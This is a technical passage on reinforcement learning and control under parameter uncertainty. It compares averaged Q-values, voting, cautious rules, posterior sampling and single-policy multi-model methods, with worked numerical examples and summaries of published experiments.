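The averaged Q-value is also exact if one policy is optimal under every draw, because the maximum then picks the same next action for all of them. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a policy can be optimal under almost every draw and still do worse on average than another policy. In their example, an action earns a reward of 1 per step in most models and loses a large amount in the rest. If it loses 199 per step in 1 per cent of the models, always taking it is optimal with a probability of 99 per cent but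 loses 1 per step on average. Choosing with equal probability between this action and one that earns nothing loses only half as much. Averaging the Q-values avoids this mistake only if the draws include one of the rare models, because otherwise the loss of 199 doesn't enter the average.

The third case is uncertainty that disappears before the next important choice, whatever the controller does. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) assumes a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one, and defines the information horizon as the first step by which every possible policy is certain to have identified the true model. From that step on, the Bayes-optimal policy is the optimal policy of the true model. A planner can therefore solve each candidate separately, use those values from the horizon onwards, and track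 the controller's knowledge only before it. Averaging is the special case in which one step is enough to identify the true model.

This condition is strict, because a single policy that avoids learning makes the horizon infinite. On the production line, for example, running slow gives no information about wear, yet averaging loses at most 2 per cent. The sum of the values of perfect information along the averaged controller's own path is therefore a more practical guide. If it is close to zero, the controller is close to Bayes-optimal, even if other paths would have left it uncertain.

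Arumugam and Singh also propose to shorten the calculation by replacing each posterior with the nearest member of a limited set. Their bound on the resulting loss grows quickly with the number of steps. For 30 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and a set that comes within 0.01 of every possible posterior, the bound is about 1,044, although the total reward can't exceed 30.

### Whether replanning is enough

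One could reply that the controller doesn't have to rely on its assumption for long, because it can update the posterior and choose again after each action, as the epidemic controller does every ten days.

Replanning works very well in one experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. A program sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its category, out of ten. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. If its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the end. If its first guess is right for 90 per cent of new pictures, it loses an average of 2 points per picture. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the categories from most to least likely, did as well in training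 and better on the new pictures.

Guessing the categories from most to least likely is the Bayes-optimal policy, and an averaged controller that replans would follow it. Its averaged value for each category is minus the probability that the category is wrong, so it guesses the most likely one first. A wrong guess removes that category from the posterior, and the controller moves on to the next most likely. The controller matches the Bayes-optimal policy even though the value of perfect information is positive at the start, because the sum of that value along the path is only an upper bound on the loss.

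Replanning doesn't help if the controller's actions produce no informative data. Driving into the corridor gives the robot no information about the docks, so the posterior is still evenly split when it has to choose. Ghosh and colleagues describe another problem in which a controller can get stuck. There are two equally likely models and three actions. Staying always gives a reward of 0. Another action gives 1 in the first model and −2 in the second, and the third action gives −2 in the first and 1 in the second.

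With a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that knows the model earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. The averaged value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for staying and −0.5 + 9 = 8.5 for each of the other actions, so a controller that maximizes the averaged value stays. It observes nothing new, replans with the same posterior and stays again, earning 0 forever. Trying either of the other actions once would have revealed the model, for a total expected return of 8.5. The value of perfect information is 1 at every step here, so the check would have detected the problem immediately.

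The epidemic controller has a weaker form of the same difficulty. Bed counts give direct evidence only about the transmission rate under the current restriction level, so the controller learns how well a semi-lockdown works mainly by imposing one. Suppose a semi-lockdown stops infections from growing in half of the draws. Each Q-table is computed as if its own draw were true, so the averaged value doesn't include the benefit of finding out whether a semi-lockdown works, even though knowing this would improve later decisions. If the average favours another level, the controller may never try a semi-lockdown, even though it replans every ten days.

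The tables also assume that the controller will know all four rates after ten days. But because of the delay between infection and intensive care, the first ten days of a new level have little effect on the bed counts. The reward lost through this assumption depends on how uncertain the four rates are, and would be small with a narrow posterior.

### Experiments that test the assumption

Abdulsamad and colleagues compared their own method, P3O, with DVRL, SLAC and DualSMC on tasks with hidden states. Only SLAC and DualSMC use the QMDP approximation. All four methods used the same procedure to track the hidden state, and each was trained from ten seeds.

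The QMDP approximation did no apparent harm on two standard control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart with the velocities hidden. In the "light-dark" task, the program had to reach a goal on a plane, but its position measurements were accurate only near a light, so the best policy was to detour to the light first. The QMDP methods did poorly because they didn't seek out the light. In a fourth task, the program could measure only its direction relative to the goal and had to weave from side to side to work out the distance. Only P3O and DVRL learned to do this.

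Abdulsamad and colleagues conclude that QMDP methods are likely to scale better where actions don't affect how much the controller learns. But QMDP can still fail under that condition, as it does in the guessing example of Krale and colleagues, where no action gives any information. The experiments by Abdulsamad and colleagues also involve hidden states that change over time rather than fixed parameters, and the four methods they compare differ in more than the QMDP assumption.

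Ghosh and colleagues tested a way to train several policies together. They treat a new environment as an "epistemic POMDP", in which each episode takes place in a model drawn from the posterior and the program doesn't know which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the real environment. They also prove that a combined policy's return is at least the average return of the individual policies, each in its own model, minus a penalty that grows with their distance from the combined policy. Policies trained separately can each do well in their own model and still combine badly.

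The LEEP method trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each one for deviating from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. On four video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels and five seeds, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three games and equalled it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the Maze game, PPO ended up worse on new levels than its random starting policy, but LEEP did not.

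In the Maze game, four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so part of LEEP's gain over PPO came from training the policies together. LEEP averages no Q-values, and its combined policy has no memory, so it can't learn about its environment during an episode. LEEP's results support joint training over the draws, but they don't test planning that accounts for future learning.

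Guez and colleagues tested such planning on four small problems with unknown transition probabilities, and BAMCP earned the highest reward on each. On a maze, it scored 965, against 818 for an earlier method that explores according to the value of perfect information. On a 10-by-10 grid, it scored 32.7, against 21.8 for the next best method. On a problem with two loops, the margin was negligible, at 387.6 against 386.

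More recent work by Chen and colleagues extends the approach to learned simulators. They started with a standard method that treats all networks in an ensemble as equally likely, then added updating of the weight given to each network, and then added tree search. On three tasks that involve controlling the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor, with three seeds each, the average return was −71.0 for the standard method, −28.0 with updating, and −20.6 with updating and search. Most of the gain came from the updating. However, the "true" reactor in these tests was itself a learned model, and the method's average results on their benchmark tasks got worse without a penalty for uncertain predictions.

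Ni and colleagues instead train one controller with memory across all the networks in their ensemble, so that it can adapt to the system during a run. In their slot-machine example, the controller briefly tries the machine that is missing from the data and then commits to the better one. This costs a little when the new machine is worse and gains a lot when it is better. They also trained the same controller without memory, so that it saw only the current state:

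| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| D4RL robotic hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| D4RL maze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

On walking and running tasks, controllers with and without memory score about the same, and which does better depends on the benchmark, perhaps because one way of moving works under most of the plausible models. In the maze, the controller without memory failed almost completely. The table leaves out the robotic-hand and maze tasks on which scores were zero, so it may overstate the average benefit of memory on those two kinds of task.

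## Combining the draws by mean, vote, caution or a single policy

A builder who has trained one Q-function per draw can average the Q-functions, take a vote, apply a cautious rule or act on a single draw, and these methods can lead to different actions. Suppose five draws give three actions the following Q-values in some state.

| Action | Draws 1 to 4 (each) | Draw 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Worst case | Votes |
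|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −40 | 0 | 20 | −20 | −40 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 9 | −1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Averaging the draws selects C, voting selects A, and both cautious rules select B. A controller that acts on one draw picked at random chooses A four times in five and B otherwise. C has the highest mean although it is not the best action under any draw. It earns 1 less than A in draws 1 to 4 and 39 more than A does in draw 5.

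The mean maximises the expected return if the Q-values are right. The vote maximises the chance that the chosen action is the best one, regardless of how much return is lost when it isn't. The worst-case rule maximises the lowest return among the draws. Subtracting the standard deviation gives up some expected return for less variation between draws.

### How repeatable each rule is

Suppose that 80 per cent of the posterior looks like draw 1 and 20 per cent looks like draw 5. Each run takes new draws, so the number of bad draws varies. The table shows how often two runs choose the same action.

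| Rule | Agreement with 5 draws | Agreement with 100 draws | Usual choice with 100 draws | Expected return of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 34% | 98% | C | 7 |
| Vote | 89% | 100% | A | 0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation, or worst case | 56% | 100% | B | 6 |
| One random draw | 68% | 68% | A or B | 1.2 |

With five draws, the mean is the least repeatable rule. It chooses A in the third of runs that contain no bad draw, as in the rare-catastrophe example, C in runs with one bad draw, and B in runs with two or more. Under the vote, A wins unless at least three of the five draws are bad, which makes the vote the most repeatable rule but also the one that earns the least. Comparing the rules only by agreement rate would therefore favor the vote.

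With 100 draws, the mean, the vote and the cautious rules each repeat their choice almost every time, but they choose three different actions. More draws therefore can't determine which rule to use. The choice of rule depends on whether the builder cares about the average return, the chance of being right or the size of the worst loss.

### Majority vote

A vote uses only the ranking of the actions within each draw, so adding 1,000 to every value in one table, or doubling them all, changes the mean Q-values but not the vote. This is useful when training has failed for some draws. The vote's choice of A is right if the −40 under draw 5 comes from a network whose values diverged, but dangerous if it is a real consequence of plausible parameters. The builder can find out which by training one more table for that draw with another seed.

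Votes can also split between similar actions. If no restrictions is the best action under three of seven draws, mild closures under two and a semi-lockdown under two, the vote selects no restrictions, although some restriction is best under four.

Q-Ising, the method introduced in *Dynamic Treatment on Networks*, uses a vote of this kind. In its setting, a planner promotes a product in a social network and can treat one person or household per period. Adopters can persuade their neighbours, but they may also drop out later. The planner has one record of past treatments and adoptions and cannot experiment. Q-Ising works as follows:

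1. Fit a model in which the chance of adopting depends on whether the household had already adopted, whether it or a neighbour received the treatment, and which neighbours had adopted. Draw parameter sets from the posterior by MCMC.
2. For each draw, predict the share of adopters in every community if the planner does nothing. These predictions and the current shares form the state.
3. Train one Q-network per draw on the recorded periods, with a penalty that lowers the values of actions the record doesn't support.
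4. Let the networks vote on which community to treat, then treat a random member of it.

The draws play a smaller role here than in posterior-averaged Q-learning. All the networks learn from the same recorded rewards, and a draw changes only the predicted shares in the state. The votes therefore don't measure how much a treatment's outcome would vary between simulators.

The experiments use the real social ties of 42 Indian villages, but the adoption is simulated. The record covers 500 periods of random treatment, and each test lasts 25 periods. For one village, the paper shows the votes of 20 networks trained on 20 draws. At first, nearly all of them choose the communities where adoption spreads fastest. Once these are saturated, the votes scatter over several communities. The paper interprets the scatter as a sign both that the social network is near a critical threshold and that the remaining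 strategies are nearly equivalent.

Vote counts alone can't show that the strategies are nearly equivalent. If community X is worth 25.1 and Y is worth 24.9 under half of the draws, and the values are swapped under the other half, a wrong choice loses only 0.2. If the values are 50 and 0, a wrong choice loses 50, but the vote splits just as evenly. The builder needs the Q-values to tell the two cases apart. Some of the scatter may come from training, since separately trained networks can disagree in a near-tie even if they use the same draw. Training several networks on one draw would have measured this, but the paper includes no such test.

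The paper states that 10 to 20 draws are enough, but it doesn't try other numbers of draws or repeat the procedure with new ones. A calculation suggests that the statement holds for the early periods but not the later ones. If 90 per cent of the posterior favours one of two communities, two runs with 10 draws each choose different communities about 0.2 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent favours it, two runs with 20 draws each choose differently about 30 per cent of the time, and bringing this below 1 per cent takes about 160 draws per run.

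The performance tests also do not cover the vote. They use a faster algorithm that finds one best-fitting parameter set, so there is only one Q-network. An ordinary Q-network that used only the record, without the adoption model, had a higher return than Q-Ising in at least 21 of the 42 villages, while Q-Ising had the higher return in at most 13. Q-Ising did better at the start of a campaign in an artificial network of 500 people. Training the 20 networks took about 20 minutes on a laptop chip, so it would have been feasible to compare the vote's return with a single network's for at least a few villages.

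### Acting on one draw at a time

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) uses a single draw for each episode. The controller draws one parameter set, follows the policy that is optimal for it until the episode ends, updates the posterior with the new observations and draws again. It tries actions in proportion to how likely they are to be best, and its choices vary less as the posterior narrows. Runs vary by design, so a low agreement rate early on is not a fault.

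Posterior sampling solves the three-action problem in which the averaged controller stays put forever. It tries the best action in whichever model it draws, which reveals the true model after one step. But it doesn't seek information for its own sake. The delivery robot would still commit without reading the sign, because committing is best under both draws. With this mistake, the robot would lose 9 points once if it had 100 loads to deliver to the same dock, but most of the achievable reward if it had only one load.

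*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) applies the idea without a simulator. Its algorithm keeps a normal distribution for every Q-value. The mean is the current Q-learning estimate, and the variance is 64H³/(n + 1), where H is the number of steps in an episode and n is the number of earlier visits to that state-action pair. At every step, it samples one value per action and takes the action with the highest sample.

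The distribution comes from treating the Q-learning target as a noisy measurement of the true Q-value. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives exactly the Q-learning update, with a learning rate of 1/n. Because the target also contains the algorithm's errors in its value estimates for later states, Agrawal and colleagues add a term that keeps the distribution wider. This changes the learning rate to (H + 1)/(H + n), which earlier work had chosen for mathematical convenience.

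The regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy, has a proven upper limit that grows roughly as H²√(SAT) for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total. No algorithm can guarantee better than H√(SAT). The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and ignoring constants, the limit is lower than the largest possible loss only after about 4 million steps.

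The noise in the proof's version is also large. With H = 10 and 10,000 visits to each action, a sampled value still has a standard deviation of about 2.5, although the total return can't exceed 10. If the better of two actions is worth 1 more, the algorithm chooses it 61 per cent of the time, and two runs disagree on 48 per cent of such decisions. This is partly because the algorithm samples each action's value separately. PSRL takes all the values from one draw, so errors that affect every action equally cancel out.

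Posterior sampling suits problems where the system restarts many times and a bad episode is acceptable, such as controlling a simulated robot or recommending items on a website. It suits the epidemic poorly, because there are 30 decisions and no second attempt.

Even for exploration, posterior sampling isn't always the best choice. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* compares it with controllers that add a bonus for uncertain values. In one test grid, every step to the right carries a small penalty, and only an unbroken series of steps to the right reaches the reward. All the methods with a bonus found the reward sooner than posterior sampling, and the paper's own method also lost much less reward in a maze of seven rooms.

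### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The same paper uses its bonus as a penalty when the controller can't explore. It chooses the policy that maximises

Q̄ + λ√U

where U is the variance of the policy's value across the sampled models. A positive λ favours uncertain actions and a negative λ avoids them. In the five-draw table, a penalty weight below 0.25 leaves C as the best action, and any larger weight changes the choice to B. The result thus depends on a number that the data don't supply, and the builder should report how the action changes with it.

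The standard deviation penalizes unusually high values as well as unusually low ones. Suppose an action D is worth 6 under draws 1 to 4 and 56 under draw 5. It is never worse than B, but its mean of 16 minus its standard deviation of 20 is −4, so a penalty weight of 1 makes the controller prefer B. The penalty also doesn't help when all draws share the same error. It would not stop the delivery robot from committing, because committing is worth 10 under both of its draws. In the paper, U refers to one policy evaluated in every model, which avoids this error.

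On 12 D4RL datasets, the controller with the penalty scored 70.2 on average, against 79.3 for the best competitor. It also used the common precaution of training two value networks and taking the lower estimate. Without that precaution it averaged 70.4, so the penalty alone was enough to keep the controller from exploiting errors in the learned models. Ni and colleagues' controller, trained without a penalty, also did well on D4RL's walking and running tasks, but it differs in too many other ways to show whether the penalty reduces reward.

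### Planning for the worse models

A controller can give more weight to draws with low values instead of subtracting a penalty. Lin, Wang and Zheng sample 10 models from a larger pool at each training iteration, keep the five that predict the lowest values, and weight each by exp(−q/λ), where q is the predicted value and λ here is a positive setting. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the model with the lowest value, and a large λ makes the weights nearly equal.

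On 18 D4RL datasets their method averaged 91.0, against 88.2 for the best competitor and 68.0 for RAMBO, which trains against worst-case models. Using only one of the five models instead of the weighted combination lowered the score by 6 to 18 points on each of 12 datasets. This is evidence for combining several models, but not for choosing the worst ones. When they skipped selection by sampling only five models and keeping them all, scores rose on all three datasets they tried, for example from 112.4 to 118.0 for a simulated two-legged walker.

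These three datasets contain some expert behaviour, so the models are probably accurate where it matters. With purely expert data, weights closer to equal also improved the score for all three robots, by 1 to 5 per cent. Lin, Wang and Zheng conclude that more caution is needed when the data are poor. Their evidence is weak, because on randomly generated data more caution raised one robot's score by 3 per cent, lowered another's by 5 per cent and barely changed the third's.

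Their method ranks the models separately at every step, which can make it more pessimistic than any single model. Suppose a delivery route has two stretches, and one draw predicts a 10-minute delay on the first while another predicts the same delay on the second. The route takes 10 extra minutes under either draw, but a rule that assumes the worst draw on each stretch counts 20 and prefers a detour that adds 15. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, by Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, describes the same problem in the standard form of worst-case planning, where every state and action can take its least favourable parameters at once. Computing each draw's return for the whole run before taking the minimum across draws avoids this problem.

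They also consider two less extreme objectives, minimax regret and the percentile rule. Minimax regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each draw and minimises the largest shortfall. In the five-draw table the largest shortfalls are 46 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, so it again chooses B. The percentile rule maximises the return that a policy reaches in a given share of the draws. For a share of 80 per cent it chooses A, which earns 10 in four of the five draws, and it places no limit on the loss in the fifth. For any higher share it chooses B.

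Caution makes most sense when a loss is irreversible, or when the controller will take actions that the data barely cover, since a lower estimate is then often closer to the truth. But a cautious rule is a bad substitute for a better posterior. The worst case also gets worse with more draws, because a larger sample contains more extreme parameter sets. A builder who uses the worst case should therefore fix the number of draws or, better, use a fixed percentile instead.

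### One policy for all draws

All the rules so far combine precomputed Q-values. Another approach is to look for the single policy with the highest average return over all the draws. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton) develops this approach for treatment decisions on which published studies disagree. Its case study concerns drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, where different models of heart disease risk lead to different recommendations but a doctor needs one treatment plan.

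For a single decision, this policy takes the action with the highest mean, which is C in the five-draw table. With several decisions, it differs from averaging optimal Q-values because it must choose the same action in a given state at a given step under every draw.

This requirement also makes the problem hard. An ordinary decision problem can be solved backwards from the last step, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the controller got there. With several draws, the best action can depend on the earlier steps, because the controller is more likely to reach a given state under some draws than others. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Even with four states, four actions and four decisions, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible policies.

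Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues search for a single policy by first finding the best policy for each model separately, which gives an upper limit on the return. They then require the same action in every model, one state and step at a time, and discard any partial policy whose upper limit is below the return of a complete policy they have already found. This solved 409 of 480 small machine-maintenance problems to within 1 per cent in five minutes each, while standard integer programming solved 50. With eight states and 20 very different models, the search often ran out of time.

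### Two faster algorithms

Weight-Select-Update gives an approximate answer in one pass:

1. Start at the last decision and compute the value of every action in every state under each draw.
2. Average these values over the draws and select the action with the highest average.
3. Under each draw, set the value of the state to the value of the selected action, even if another action would be better for that draw.
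4. Move back one decision and repeat.

Step 3 removes the overestimate in the delivery robot's problem. The robot must choose one direction in the corridor for both draws, so committing gets its correct value of 0.

But the algorithm still undervalues the sign. It gives both draws equal weight in every state, including the state "the sign showed left", which the robot can reach only if left is correct. Both directions therefore appear to be worth 0 there. If ties go to the left, reading the sign appears to be worth −1, and the robot returns its load for 4 points.

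Su and Petrik (2023), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, correct the weights on the draws. Their algorithm starts with some policy and calculates, for every step, the joint probability that a given draw is true and the controller is in a given state. It then works backwards as before, weighting the draws by these probabilities, and repeats both passes until the return stops improving. They prove that no repetition lowers the average return over the draws.

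The robot's problem shows that the starting policy can matter. If the first policy picks actions at random, the state "the sign showed left" has positive probability only under the "left" draw. The algorithm learns to go left there, and the robot reads the sign and earns 9. If the first policy is the one from Weight-Select-Update, the robot never reads the sign. The states after reading it then have probability zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing actions in them, and the robot still earns only 4. In a pest-control problem, Su and Petrik tried three starting policies, and the returns were practically the same from the third repetition on. Trying several starting policies can still protect against a poor one.

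They tested the algorithm on five problems, computing the policy for each from one set of posterior draws and evaluating it on a separate set. The numbers are average returns, in thousands for HIV treatment.

| Method | River swimming | Pest control, 1,000 draws | Pest control, 100 draws | Inventory | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, coordinate ascent | 204 | −361 | −1,067 | 323 | 42 |
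| One policy, Weight-Select-Update | 203 | −542 | −1,915 | 323 | 42 |
| Mean model | 201 | −704 | −2,147 | 323 | 42 |
| Averaged optimal Q-values (QMDP) | 190 | none | none | none | 40 |
| Posterior sampling | 167 | −1,761 | −2,857 | 327 | −1 |
| True model known in advance | 210 | −168 | −882 | 332 | 53 |

QMDP earned less than the single policy in both problems where it finished, even though it can respond to what it observes and the single policy can't. Its returns also varied more, with a standard deviation of 213 against 96 in the river problem. Two problems are too few to conclude much, but they compare the methods directly on test draws. On the other three problems, QMDP ran for more than 15 hours without producing a result. Those run times reflect the general-purpose solver that Su and Petrik used, so they are little evidence of how much computation it takes to train 25 Q-tables.

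Posterior sampling did badly on four of the problems, which had only 15 or 50 decisions, but did best on inventory. On the smaller pest-control problem, coordinate ascent closed 85 per cent of the gap between the mean model and a controller that uses the true model. It took about 5 minutes on that problem, compared with less than half a minute for the mean model, and 70 minutes on the larger one, compared with 28.

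A builder who has no table of transition probabilities can apply step 3 inside Q-learning by training all K tables side by side. When table k updates an entry, its target uses Q_k(s′,a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest average over all the tables in state s′, rather than the action with the highest value in table k. Every table then estimates the value of the same policy, so the average no longer assumes that the controller will soon know the true parameters. This takes little more computation than training the tables separately. But a\* can keep changing while the tables learn, and without a fixed last decision to work back from, it is not guaranteed to settle.

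### When the mean model is enough

In the inventory and HIV problems, the mean model's policy earned as much as the policy from either single-policy algorithm, and in the river problem it came within 2 per cent. To study when to expect this, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues generated machine-maintenance problems in which the models' transition probabilities varied by a controlled amount around a common mean, then compared the best single policy with the policy for the mean model.

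Steimle and colleagues controlled the variation with a concentration parameter, which acts like a number of observed transitions for each state and action. They tried values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 10 and 100, the best single policy gained little over the mean model. At 0.1 and 1, the gain could be large, and the choice between the average, worst-case and regret objectives mattered more. The factory's record of 20 fast runs falls in the range where the mean model did well, which fits the earlier finding that the builder could use the mean wear rate and lose almost nothing. The problems had four states, and Steimle and colleagues caution that other problems may behave differently.

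A builder can check with little computation whether Weight-Select-Update improves on the mean model by training a policy with each and simulating both under a few hundred new draws. If the returns are close, the mean-model policy is preferable because it is simpler and doesn't depend on a small set of draws.

The single policy has a weakness too, because it never learns from new data. Su and Petrik prove that in some problems the loss of any such policy grows in proportion to the number of steps. A gambler who must commit to one of two slot machines, each equally likely to be the better one, loses the same expected amount on every play, while one who watches the results soon switches if the first choice was worse. Recomputing the policy from an updated posterior avoids part of this loss, within the limits of replanning described earlier.

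### Returning more than one action

When two actions have nearly equal averages, the controller can return both and leave the choice to an operator or a fixed secondary rule. In the five-draw table, a tolerance of 1.5 gives the set {B, C}. An operator who dislikes large losses would choose B, although its average is 1 lower than C's, and one who wants to avoid disruption would keep whichever of the two is already in use. Two runs are also more likely to return overlapping sets than to return the same single action.

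The builder should set the tolerance in units of reward, because a tolerance based on the standard error can admit bad actions. In the table, C beats A by 7 on average, but the standard error of that difference is 7.2 because all the evidence against A comes from one draw. A rule that keeps every action within two standard errors of the best would return all three. That result fairly reflects how little five draws establish, but it doesn't help an operator choose an action, which is a reason to take more draws.

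Small losses can also add up. If a controller accepts an action whose Q-value is within 1 of the best at every step, its total loss can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for a discount factor of 0.95. This limit holds only if the Q-values are right. For the delivery robot, a tolerance of 1 would allow both committing, with an averaged value of 10, and reading the sign, with 9. An operator could then choose to read the sign, although the averaged values alone would not justify it.

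## Whether the controlled system itself stays stable

A controller can earn a reasonable return in a simulator while the system it controls slowly drifts out of control. We can see how this happens in linear systems, because we can calculate their stability exactly.

### Stability and short simulations

In the simplest linear system, x′ = ax + bu, the state x is the deviation from the target, u is the control input and x′ is the next deviation. A linear controller applies u = kx, where k is the gain, so each step multiplies the deviation by a + bk. The controlled system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. With several state variables, a, b and k become matrices A, B and K, and the system is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK has an absolute value below 1. Random disturbances keep changing the state of a stable system, but the state's variance stays bounded.

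Engineers often score such controllers by a quadratic cost, like x² + u² per step, which they minimise instead of maximising a reward. If the closed loop is unstable, the average cost over unlimited time is infinite. A simulation has finite length, so its average cost is finite even if the system is unstable.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. The true system has a = 1.05 and b = 1, the estimate of a is 1.01, and the cost, x² + 1,000u², penalises control heavily. With the best gain for the estimate, −0.0424, a deviation in the true system grows by 0.76 per cent per step. After 20 steps it is only 16 per cent larger, which is easy to miss among random disturbances, but after 1,000 steps it is more than 1,800 times larger.

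Discounting also hides instability. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total discounted cost stays finite even if the deviation grows by 2.5 per cent per step.

### An input with an unknown sign

Averaging Q-values can fail to stabilise a system that every one of its draws can stabilise. Take x′ = 1.2x + bu, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a cost of x² + u² per step without discounting. If the controller knows b, the lowest total cost from state x is Px², where P solves the Riccati equation

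P = 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P)

The solution is P = 1.95 for both signs. The Q-value of an input, here a cost, is x² + u² + P(1.2x + bu)², which gives

Q₊(x,u) = 3.81x² + 4.69xu + 2.95u²

Q₋(x,u) = 3.81x² − 4.69xu + 2.95u²

The best input is −0.79x under the first draw and +0.79x under the second. Either input shrinks the deviation to 41 per cent of its size at each step if its draw has the right sign of b. But the cross terms cancel when the two Q-functions are averaged, leaving 3.81x² + 2.95u². This is lowest at u = 0, so the averaged controller applies no input and the deviation grows 6.2-fold in ten steps. Starting from x = 1, the total cost predicted by the averaged Q-value is 3.81 over all time, but the actual cost of the first ten steps is 85.

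The averaged Q-values assume that the sign will be known after the next action. Replanning doesn't correct this, because when the input is zero, the next state is 1.2 times the current state under both signs, so the posterior stays evenly split.

An uneven sample changes this slightly. If 13 of 25 draws have b = +1, the averaged gain is −0.03, and the deviation grows by 17 per cent per step if b is +1 and by 23 per cent if it is −1. A controller that updates its posterior can then learn the sign of b from the effect of its own small input, even though it did not choose the input for that purpose, but a controller that is trained once and then left unchanged cannot.

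No other fixed gain would help either. Stability requires k between −2.2 and −0.2 if b is +1, and between 0.2 and 2.2 if b is −1, and these ranges don't overlap. Every fixed gain therefore has an infinite expected cost, so searching for the one with the best average over the draws also fails. A gain that changes between steps can work. Without disturbances, a gain of −1.2 at one step and +1.2 at the next brings the deviation to zero within two steps, whether b is +1 or −1.

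A controller that learns can do better still. From x = 1, an input of 0.5 leads to 1.7 if b is +1 and to 0.7 if b is −1. One observation reveals the sign of b, and the controller can then use the right gain, for an expected total cost of 4.55. Without disturbances, any input except zero reveals the sign. With disturbances, the input has to be large enough to separate the two outcomes. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, an input of 0.5 separates the outcomes by ten standard deviations, while an input of 0.05 separates them by one and leaves a 31 per cent chance of guessing the sign wrong.

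Control theorists have studied this problem directly. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (2020) gives the example of a double integrator, a system whose input changes its velocity rather than its position. When the sign of the input is unknown, an adaptive controller can stabilise the system but no linear feedback can. In *Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign*, Rantzer (2019) derived the optimal controller for a related case, where the sign of the system's own dynamics is unknown. This controller estimates the sign from past data and then acts like an ordinary feedback controller.

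### Draws that differ only in strength

Averaging works well if the draws agree on which way to push. Suppose b is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability and everything else stays the same. Solving the Riccati equation for each value gives:

| b | P | Optimal gain | Coefficient of xu | Coefficient of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.35 | −0.90 | 4.52 | 2.51 |
| 1.2 | 1.71 | −0.71 | 4.93 | 3.46 |
| Average | | −0.79 | 4.72 | 2.98 |

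The averaged gain is −4.72/(2 × 2.98) = −0.79. With this gain, the deviation shrinks to 0.57 of its previous value at each step if b is 0.8 and to 0.25 if b is 1.2, so the system is stable in both cases. Any gain between −1.83 and −0.25 stabilises the system for both values of b.

With one state and one input, the averaged gain lies between the smallest and largest of the draws' optimal gains. The gains that stabilise a given draw form an interval, so if each draw's optimal gain stabilises all the draws, the averaged gain does too. This argument fails with more state variables, because the average of two stabilising gains can fail to stabilise the system.

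Averaging can even stabilise a system that a controller based on the best estimate doesn't. In the example by Fujinami and colleagues, suppose the posterior puts equal weight on a = 0.97 and a = 1.05, so its mean is the estimate of 1.01. Averaging the two Q-functions gives a gain of −0.062, whereas the estimate gives −0.042. With the averaged gain, the deviation at a = 1.05 shrinks by 1.2 per cent per step instead of growing. The draw a = 1.05 is harder to control and has a much larger P than the other draw, 112 against 14, so it dominates the average.

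### Optimising the average cost under a stability requirement

The examples suggest looking for one gain that minimises the expected cost over the posterior and stabilises every draw. Umenberger and Schön (2018) gave an early statement of this approach in *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*. A posterior over A and B almost always gives some weight to systems that no controller can stabilise, so the expected cost is infinite whatever the controller does, as in the sign example. They therefore keep only draws from a 95 per cent confidence region, discard any that cannot be stabilised, and average the cost over the rest.

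Their algorithm first looks for a gain with a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of the state's size that shrinks at every time step under every draw. This condition is demanding, so the first gain is cautious. Each later iteration improves the gain by minimising a convex upper bound on the average cost. The bound equals the true average cost at the current gain, so the cost never rises and every sampled system stays stable. The final gain is a local optimum and may not be the best overall. If it also has a common Lyapunov function, it stabilises every weighted average of the sampled systems too.

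Umenberger and Schön tested several controllers on simulated systems that drift slowly away from the target without control. They drew 5,000 new models from the confidence region and counted how many each controller failed to stabilise. The table shows the median share of failures over 50 experiments.

| Controller | 3 state variables | 12 state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true system | 61.6% | 100% |
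| Optimal for the best estimate | 28.8% | 94.3% |
| Average cost over the draws, all stabilised | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Worst-case design | 0% | 0% |

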